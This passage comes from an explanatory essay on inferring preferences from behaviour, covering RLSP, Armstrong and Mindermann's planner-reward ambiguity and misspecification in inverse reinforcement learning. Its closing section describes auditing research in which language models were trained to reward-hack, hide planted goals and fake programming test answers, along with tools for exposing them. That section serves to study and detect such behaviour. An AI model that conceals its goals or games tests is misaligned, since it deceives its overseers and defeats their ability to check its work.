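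The robot can learn this much from a single state only because it already knows a great deal. It needs to know the environment's dynamics to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might infer that Alice had deliberately made her vase dusty.

People rely on the same kind of knowledge. In a review of how people interpret physical traces, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people usually take order as a sign that someone has been there, but that this tendency can disappear or reverse when something like gravity could have produced the order. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021) found that children can also draw conclusions from missing traces, and that they consider how hard it would have been to hide the evidence. This is close to asking how hard it would have been to leave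 the vase unbroken.

The robot also needs a good list of features that Alice's reward can depend on. If the reward could be any function of the state, a function that gave 1 to the room's exact current state and 0 to every other state would explain the evidence very well. The robot would then try to keep everything where it is, including the crumbs.

Shah and colleagues also tell the robot how long Alice has been acting, and they vary this number. If the robot assumes she has taken only one or two steps, almost any reward could explain them. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it underestimates her interest in apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggests that she didn't want them much. In the battery room, overestimating the time means the robot has to assume that Alice waited until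 the 98th step to replace the battery, which hardly any reward would explain.

The starting state matters less in most of these tests. When the robot doesn't know it, the robot infers weaker preferences, because some of the apples might have been in the basket all along, but it still picks apples and avoids the nearby vase. When the robot knows where Alice started, it wrongly infers that she likes walking on carpet, because most of the routes she could have taken cross one. This mistake almost disappears when the starting state is unknown.

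Shah and colleagues conclude that assuming the wrong length of time does limited harm, because the robot falls back on its instructions. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, call the method "highly sensitive" to the length assumed. Both descriptions are fair, but falling back on the instructions helps little when following them would break the vase, or when there are none, as in the apple test.

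Some preferences leave no trace of effort. People want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The method also assumes that one person produced the state. In a shared kitchen, the position of the kettle may be a compromise that suits nobody, and a robot that attributed it to one person would infer a preference no one has. Lindner and colleagues expect places with several people to need new algorithms.

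### Simulating the past with neural networks

RLSP needs a world small enough for a computer to add up all the histories. Deep RLSP, an algorithm by Lindner and colleagues, extends it to simulated bodies with many joints. One neural network learns the features by converting each state into 30 numbers from which it can reconstruct the state. A second predicts which action probably led to a state, and a third estimates the state before that action. Together they let the program simulate backwards from the observed state.

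The program simulates backwards to an earlier state, then forwards from that state using its current guess at the reward, and compares the features of the two simulations. Suppose the vase is intact but the current guess is that Alice wants it broken. The backward simulations contain an intact vase and the forward ones end with a broken vase, so the program lowers the reward it assigns to broken vases.

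Deep RLSP still needs a simulator that runs forwards. When Lindner and colleagues tried learning the simulator too, the resulting behaviour didn't work in the actual environment. They also kept the original hand-written features in the grid worlds, since nothing about a particular square would let a network identify it as an important door. With those features, Deep RLSP behaved as the old method had.

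For the harder tests, they trained an agent on the true reward, then used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from a single state in that agent's behaviour. They trained a new agent on the inferred reward and scored it on the true one. The table compares Deep RLSP with two simpler approaches. One ignores the past and rewards any state whose features resemble the observed state. The other is an imitation method that also receives the action taken in that state and the state that followed. Scores are averages over three runs.

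| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Resemblance only | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP learns something in every task, but on three of the four it does worse than the method that ignores history. This is probably because each state includes the speed of the joints as well as their positions, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of what running involves. The pendulum result is also less reliable than it looks, because the reported error is so large that one run must have scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. Lindner and colleagues also had to include an expert's balancing in the networks'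 training data, because a pendulum falls quickly when an agent acts at random.

Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over. The resemblance method produced nothing similar. The joints' low speed was a useful clue, since a cheetah in the middle of a flip would have been moving faster. A leap was harder to learn from one state, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to reproduce it fairly closely. These judgements come from watching videos, because an attempt to measure the similarity was inconclusive.

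Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train the networks that run backwards. The networks' errors accumulate, and simulating 30 steps into the past worked worse than simulating 10. Agents trained thoroughly on the rewards inferred for these two skills also did worse than the ones Deep RLSP had trained only lightly along the way. The jumping became very erratic, and the balancing agents tended to fall over or do forward flips. Deep RLSP had learned to imitate the skills reasonably well, but the rewards it inferred did not describe the skills' goals well.

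### Crumbs and unfinished journeys

Psychologists have studied the same kind of inference in people. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people plans of 23 rooms, each with a small pile of cookie crumbs. They judged which of three corners the person who dropped the crumbs had been heading for, and which door that person had entered through. The predictions of a model that summed over the possible paths had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' answers. The model assumed that the crumbs were equally likely to be dropped on any square of the path, so crumbs on a given square were three times as probable if the path through it was 4 squares long as if it was 12.

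The model needed over 300,000 simulated paths for each possible goal because most of them missed the crumbs. Chandra and colleagues get similar results with 10. They start at the observed position and trace paths backwards and forwards from it, much as graphics programs trace light backwards from the camera rather than forwards from every lamp. Their model's answers correlated strongly with those of 200 people, including on puzzles where someone had to fetch a key before reaching a gem, and on puzzles about which word someone was spelling with blocks when a fire alarm interrupted them.

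Their method also drops two of RLSP's assumptions. It considers histories of every length, so nobody has to specify how long the person has been acting. It also allows the observed state to be partway through a plan, whereas RLSP treats that state as the end of one. Under RLSP's assumption, a robot that arrived the day before Alice moved house might conclude that she likes living among cardboard boxes. However, Chandra and colleagues need a list of possible goals, and their program checks every one.

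More recent household robots can use a language model's general knowledge in place of simulated histories. *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to infer how someone has organised a shelf and decide where a new object belongs, without being told the person's preferences. This avoids writing down features and dynamics, but an arrangement alone doesn't show whether anyone chose it. Mugs may stand beside the cereal because Alice likes them there, or because that was the only free space when she unpacked.

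Records of earlier arrangements would help distinguish between these explanations, and *EgoAsk* (2026) describes systems that use such records along with the current scene. Physical traces could also help. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) combines ordinary images with heat and ultraviolet traces to reconstruct what someone recently did in a place. If such traces showed that Alice had often walked right beside the distant vase, its survival would be some evidence that she cared about it.

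## A person whose biases are unknown

A woman tells her friends that she is on a diet, and every morning she buys a doughnut on her way to work. Most people would say that she wants to be healthy but finds doughnuts hard to resist. This explanation combines a goal with a bias that keeps her from achieving it, but a different goal paired with a different bias could also explain what she says and does.

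*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls whatever turns a goal into behaviour a *planner*. A planner takes a reward function and produces a policy, so it includes all of a person's good sense and biases. At least four combinations of goal and planner fit the woman's behaviour.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
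| Health | Sensibly, except that she gives in when a doughnut is near |
| Doughnuts, and her friends' approval | Perfectly rationally, which includes telling her friends what they like to hear |
| Nothing in particular | She would do the same things whatever she wanted |
| No doughnuts, and her friends' disapproval | Perversely, always choosing the worst action for her goal |

All four predict the same doughnut and the same remark about dieting. Asking her what she really wants wouldn't show which one is right, because her answer is one more action that any of these planners could produce. To believe it, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

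In physics this kind of ambiguity would be harmless. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, so a physicist could use either theory and get the same results. But someone who wants to help the woman has to choose between the explanations of her behavior. If she is weak-willed, a household robot should walk her to work by another street, and if she just likes doughnuts, it should have one waiting. A comment under the post describes a worse mistake. People who tried heroin would probably behave as though they wanted it, so a machine could infer that everyone wants heroin and that not taking it is an error.

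### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage. The observer knows the environment and the woman's complete policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are *compatible* with the policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

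In an invented example, the woman encounters doughnuts in two situations, at the shop and at parties, and has one of three goals. She can accept or refuse in each situation, so there are four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each goal, so there are 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64, possible planners. Whichever goal she has, exactly 16 of them lead her to accept in both situations. If all 64 are equally probable, accepting in both has a likelihood of 1/4 under every goal, so by Bayes' rule, observing it does not change the probability of any goal.

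Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by fixing the planner in advance, usually as noisily rational. Some ambiguity remains, but new environments can reduce it, as the parrot's faulty wiring did. New environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the policy in the theorem already specifies what the agent does in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They call the missing premises *normative assumptions*. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone can't supply them.

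Their next result concerns how badly a helper could do. The *regret* of a policy is the gap between the reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this from Everitt and colleagues (2017), and a short argument shows why it holds. Take the reward function for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and call the gap *M*. Let *V* be what the helper earns. Changing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best one and the helper's earnings into −*V*. Adding the helper's regret before and after the change gives

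$$(\text{best} - V) + (V - \text{worst}) = M$$

so at least one of the two regrets must be *M*/2 or more. For example, suppose the woman values a doughnut at 1 and a salad at −1, or the other way round. A robot that always serves doughnuts risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 in either case, and no other method can guarantee less.

In 2018, one of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, thought this added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved and considered the results about simplicity the main contribution.

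### Short explanations that are wrong

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. One might hope that the silly explanations of the woman's behaviour would need longer programs than the sensible one, but three silly explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be:

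- She wants nothing, and her planner returns her policy regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Given a program for her policy, a programmer could produce any of the three silly pairs by adding a few lines. No compatible pair, sensible or silly, can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. Suppose that the shortest program is 1,000,000 bits long, that applying a planner takes 100 bits, and that the extra lines take 200. Every compatible pair is then at least 999,900 bits long, and the three silly ones are at most 1,000,200.

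Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express such steps briefly. (Without that condition, one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is "0" and all the others are thousands of pages long.) They prove in the same way that every compatible pair has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite reward function. The counterpart's planner reverses the sign of any reward function it receives, then plans as the original would. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same.

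Explanations of "similar length" can still differ greatly in probability. Under the prior that Orseau and colleagues suggested, which halves with each extra bit, a difference of only 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another. The proof therefore allows the sensible explanation to be more probable than the three silly ones, if it happens to be the shortest. The twin is harder to rule out, because "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally easy to program, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

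Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, but the first silly explanation runs about as fast as the policy. The other two can be made nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Even if the planner and the reward function had to be equally complicated, an explanation could use the first trick in some situations and the second in the rest.

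### Is the sensible explanation any longer?

Occam's razor leads to the wrong choice among these only if the sensible explanation is noticeably longer than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and they argue for this but do not prove it.

They argue first that a sensible explanation contains detailed information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and biases would need to include the size of every such effect. The silly explanations need no list of mistakes, because the first two imply that she never makes one and the third implies that she makes one at every step.

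They also argue that people draw the line between goals and mistakes in different places. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Brück, who found archaeologists applying a modern Western idea of what is practical. If sensible people would divide the woman's behaviour differently, picking one division requires information that her behaviour doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple way to make this division for thousands of years without finding one.

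The argument about detail is incomplete, because the woman's policy is also very long. The shortest way to produce it might be to describe her goals and biases, and then the silly explanations would have to include the sensible one and would be slightly longer. The long search is weak evidence too, since physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature and few of them think Occam's razor is at fault. The disagreement between sensible people is more persuasive. A NeurIPS reviewer asked for more support for this step and accepted the explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann sent in reply. Even if the conjecture is false, the twin with the opposite goal is still a problem.

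### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and thinks it is wide open.

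If a program only has to imitate the woman, a more accurate model of her behaviour is always better, and a perfect one buys a doughnut every morning, as she does. The difficulty arises when the program has to help her do better than she does alone. It must then discard some of her behaviour as error and keep the rest, and even a perfectly accurate model would not show which parts are errors. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair".

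He doubts that a model of human error would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour, because people aren't rational agents with some noise added. He thinks the most likely principled answer to the question of what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a dieter's goals. Better cognitive science might answer the question, but he thinks it would more likely show that the question wasn't well defined.

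Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains in which people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, which fits the success with Pittsburgh's taxi drivers. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company. Buying breakfast is a narrow domain too, so the approach also depends on people being reasonably good at getting what they want in the domain.

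### Writing the biases in

One approach is to list the likely biases and infer which ones the person has along with their goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first part of a delay and then more slowly. In a simple version, the value of a reward *d* days away is divided by 1 + *d*. Such a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (about 3.4 against 3.2).

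The same formula can produce a sincere dieter who buys doughnuts. Suppose a doughnut gives her pleasure worth 10 when she eats it and regret worth −12 the next day. A week ahead, its value to her is

$$\frac{10}{8} - \frac{12}{9} \approx -0.08$$

so she plans not to have one. At the counter, it is

$$10 - \frac{12}{2} = 4$$

and she buys it. An observer who assumed she was rational would conclude that, all things considered, she is glad to have the doughnut. Without discounting, it leaves her 2 worse off.

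Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of people with this bias. A *naive* person doesn't foresee that she will give in, so she sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes to a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their program uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of kind of person, goals, beliefs, strength of discounting and amount of noise best explain a journey.

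In one test, a character ended up at a doughnut shop on two journeys and took a detour to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café. A version without the bias inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, and 27 of them (54%) chose the café. The researchers present this as agreement with the program, but a split of 27 to 23 could easily happen by chance. The result does suggest that people don't simply count visits.

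Evans and colleagues also asked 71 people to explain a single journey in their own words. Many suggested that the character didn't know something, perhaps that a nearer doughnut shop was open or that the noodle shop they had set out for was closed. The program favoured the same three kinds of explanation as the participants did. But these tests compare the program only with human judgement, so they measure how far it agrees with people, not whether either is right. The researchers list finding another standard as a priority.

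A bias can even make goals easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for her favourite. An observer who mistook the optimist for a rational person would lose this advantage and might conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

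### Learning the biases

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one approach is to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated characters in 14-by-14 grids. Some characters were rational. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping, and each kind also had a version that made random errors. A neural network served as the planner and predicted what the character would do, given a map and its rewards.

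Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to assume something about how the characters plan. They assumed that a character plans in the same way in similar grids, and then tried two further assumptions separately. In one method, they gave the program the rewards in 7,000 grids, which it used to learn the planner before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the characters were nearly rational. They first trained the planner, a neural network, to imitate a rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together to fit the characters' behaviour.

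They scored each method by the reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The averages below cover six kinds of character without random errors and six with them.

| Method | No random errors | Random errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the character is rational | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
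| Learn the planner where rewards are known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Start from rationality, then learn both | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Learn both from scratch | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Assume rationality, with exact calculation | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Both learning methods beat the fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the neural network planned only approximately. With a rational character, exact calculation recovered 98% of the possible reward and the learned planners about 87%. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. That is true of the characters without random errors, including most of the biased ones, but exact calculation did far worse than learning on the characters with random errors. Real people have biases and also make random errors, so the results seem more encouraging than their conclusion.

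The method that learned everything from scratch best illustrates Christiano's argument. It correctly predicted what rational characters would do in grids with new walls 72% of the time, while no other method exceeded 64%. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. It had found a combination of planner and reward that reproduced the behaviour, but nothing in the data distinguished the right combination from others that also reproduced it.

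*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also proposes learning how goals lead to behaviour from tasks in which the goal is known. Sometimes it is easy to justify treating a goal as known. Rawat and Rust, for example, describe a player serving in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If an analyst can take those payoffs for granted, they can infer the player's beliefs about their chances from their choices. But someone has to decide which tasks have a known goal. A father playing chess with his small daughter may be trying to lose, and a program built on the assumption that he wants to win would mistake his deliberate losing for bad planning.

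### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether a roughly correct model of human error is good enough depends on the kind of error. If an observer assumes the person is perfectly rational, any departure from perfect rationality can lead the observer to infer a reward that favours the wrong actions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still infer a reward that favours the right actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, even if the observer is wrong about how the noise works or how much there is. The dieter doesn't meet this condition if she really wants to be healthy, because her most frequent action is the mistake, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality will infer that she wants the doughnut.

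None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong environment dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the error can be, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Any mistake about the discount factor, however small, produces an error of at least about 0.5 for some reward functions.

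A small mistake about how a person discounts the future becomes a large mistake about their goals whenever big gains and losses nearly cancel. Suppose a man can borrow £900 now and repay £1,000 in a year, and he values money a year away at 0.9 of its present worth. He is indifferent, so he borrows half the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates that repayment costs him £910 in present terms, and wrongly infers that he values being in debt at £10 per loan. If the loan and repayment were a thousand times larger, the observer would put that value at £10,000.

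The observer could avoid this by assuming that the man cares only about money and adjusting the discount factor to fit. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. They also acknowledge that their measure is demanding. It ignores the size of rewards, so confusing a man who chooses tea 50.1% of the time with one who chooses coffee 50.1% of the time can count as a complete reversal, even though the mistake would matter little to either man.

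Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they prove that under certain assumptions the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. If those assumptions hold, more accurate models of people would steadily produce better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also say that another assumption is hard to interpret and has not been shown to hold normally.

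A mistake about the available options can be just as harmful. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, such a mistake leads a robot to infer the opposite of the true reward. For example, the dieter might choose a plain doughnut because it is the healthiest thing left in the shop. A robot that thinks the shop still has fruit and salad would conclude that she had picked the unhealthiest thing there.

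### People seem to manage

People usually infer one another's goals well enough to drive, trade and bring up children. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. A machine could learn these assumptions from the judgements people make about each other. From thousands of cases in which people said "she gave in" or "she changed her mind", it could learn to distinguish acting against a goal from changing it, as people do. Language models may already have learned much of this from human writing.

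A few obvious constraints would also rule out the silliest explanations. In a discussion under Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, one commenter describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. Any explanation on which the commenter would rather have been stabbed can be rejected immediately. Armstrong replies that a vast number of bad explanations would survive each such test, and that adding enough tests to exclude them all amounts to writing the right answer by hand. The commenter answers that a program should be able to generalise from a reasonable number of examples.

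The commenter is probably right about ordinary cases like the sandwich. It is less clear what a machine should learn where people disagree, as the participants did about the café and the doughnut shop. Another commenter suggests that people understand each other well only because they mostly deal with people like themselves. A machine trained on human judgements learns what people would *say* the woman wants, and treating this as what she actually wants is another normative assumption. That assumption may be good on the whole, but a machine trained by people who thought depression was laziness would infer that depressed people want to stay in bed.

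### Looking inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern behaviour, but brains and programs also have internal structure, which may show how goals and planning are divided. In one of their own examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens would beat. Bob is betting very confidently. She calls, and the hand ends. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

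If Alice were a program, one could read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. The code would therefore provide evidence that her policy in this situation doesn't. Human brains may contain similar calculations. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies in which calculations of expected value best explain people's motivation.

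However, reading the code relies on knowing that a variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents that, and a brain has no labels. The work on microprocessors and neural networks shows how easily an observer can misread a part's role. In a discussion under another of Armstrong's posts, Steven Byrnes guesses that even a perfect model of the brain wouldn't help without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

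In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until somebody presses a switch, then presses a second button. Even knowing its whole program doesn't settle whether the switch overrides what the agent wants, frees it to do what it always wanted, or changes what it enjoys. Such a simple agent may not want anything, but the same question arises for people. Armstrong and Mindermann mention machines that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from the sales that people love the product.

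One commenter proposes an evolutionary test, in which pressing the switch damages the agent if it reduces the agent's fitness. This brings back the idea that a thing's purpose is what it was selected for. The test would give a definite answer, but contraception would also count as a malfunction.

### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an observer can use how a person's values fit together to infer what that person wants. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never met the cousin and has no record of how he behaves around scorpions. He infers this from things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

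De Font-Reaulx expresses this as a formula. The value of an outcome is its value for its own sake, *r*, plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they value:

$$V(\text{outcome}) = r(\text{outcome}) + \text{expected effect on other valued outcomes}$$

Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she rates the injection itself at −2, the reduced risk is worth 6 to her and being vaccinated is worth 4 overall, so she will probably have it. An observer who sees her get vaccinated can, in turn, infer that she wants to avoid flu. An observer using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude instead that she enjoys being vaccinated, because a reward function specifies what is valuable but not why.

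This approach could help with the dieter. If she also takes the stairs, has given up smoking and never misses a check-up, one goal, health, explains most of what she does, and a weakness for doughnuts explains the rest. Under the rival account, each healthy habit needs a separate explanation. This argument is much better than any an observer could make from the doughnuts alone, and it can extend to situations that nobody has faced before.

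It still assumes that people mostly choose sensible means to their ends, which is part of what the observer is trying to find out. It also doesn't rule out the twin with the opposite goal. Every value in the formula is built from the *r* terms, so reversing all their signs reverses every value and leaves the connections between them intact. A planner who wanted to be ill, but perversely chose the worst means to that end, would also take the stairs and see her doctor.

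De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief. He imagines a person who values smoking only because they wrongly think it does almost no harm. A machine could serve what this person wants now, or what they would want if they knew the facts. But the dieter already knows what a doughnut does to her diet, so giving her better information wouldn't show whether the machine should serve her plan to diet or her desire for a doughnut at the counter.

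## Language models with undisclosed or unknown goals

Nobody can check an inference about what the dieter really wants, because there is nowhere to look up the answer. With a language model, researchers can plant a goal themselves and ask people who don't know it to find it, so they can check the answers. They call this an *auditing game*.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained for *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. They also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams discovered the objective.

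If the model hadn't been trained to conceal its goal, the auditors might have learned it just by asking. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique for getting around this training. A chat model normally writes only the assistant's turns in a conversation, and the concealment training applies mainly to those turns. The auditor instead has the model write the user's next message, which may contain information that the assistant's replies leave out.

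The success of three of the four teams is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one objective, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each attempt without knowing the answer.

### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents to audit many more models. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download. One copy subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and a third gets increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

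The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used examples of unrevealing replies to questions that had previously led models to confess, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models.

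The auditor was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one more tool, such as *prefilling*, which forces the model to begin its reply with words the auditor chooses. *Text completion* has the model continue a text outside any conversation. *Steering* alters the model's internal activity, here to make it more honest. For the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor.

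| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

These figures are generous because the auditor gave a final list of ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, even if it did not know which one to believe.

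The results also depend heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of cases when the model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In the second case, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models one with a real concealed goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that all of theirs may be easier to audit than a model whose goal emerged by itself, since such narrow training tends to leave readable traces.

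Tools for inspecting a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on models with the stronger training they did slightly worse than chatting alone. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. Auditors who could only chat with it discovered this in 1 run out of 16, and auditors with a sparse autoencoder discovered it in 8.

Often the auditor had the evidence but couldn't think of the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on, and auditors mistook this for flattery even after reading a direct description of it. Steering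 models towards honesty made the auditors do worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditors followed these false leads.

Several of the 14 behaviours are hardly goals. Finding in an audit that a model flatters everyone doesn't show whether it is trying to please people or just produces flattery, the way the blue-minimizing robot just fires at blue.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

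Most language models have no planted goal, and it isn't obvious that they have goals in any useful sense. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) follow Dennett in asking how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues estimated the probability that a system is an agent, whereas MacDermott and colleagues measure how strongly its behaviour is directed towards a particular goal.

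Their example is another mouse, which can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If the goal is cheese, the observer predicts the mouse's moves with noisy rationality, choosing whatever noise parameter β fits best. The score is the improvement over guessing at random:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \ln P_\beta(\text{move}) - \ln \frac{1}{\text{number of possible moves}}$$

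The best β here makes the mouse go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. The scores add up over repeated choices. If the mouse goes to the cheese 8 times out of 10, the record is about 7 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random movement. If it goes all 10 times, the record is 1,024 times as probable.

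A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When the goal is unknown, the observer tries many reward functions and keeps the one that scores highest. This can pick out the wrong goal even when the agent behaves perfectly. In one simulation, MacDermott and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a goal region, then enlarged the region. The score for the true reward fell because success had become easy and was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was trying to achieve it. But the agent always went to the nearest squares in the region, so a reward for those squares alone still predicted its path very well.

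The main difficulty with language models is choosing what the goal could be about. As with the dieter, a goal of doing exactly what the model does can fit its behavior perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. The observer has to choose some effect of the text, such as whether a customer buys something, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong effect. The observer must also be able to try other policies in the same environment, which is much easier in a small grid than in a shop.

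### Failure and ability

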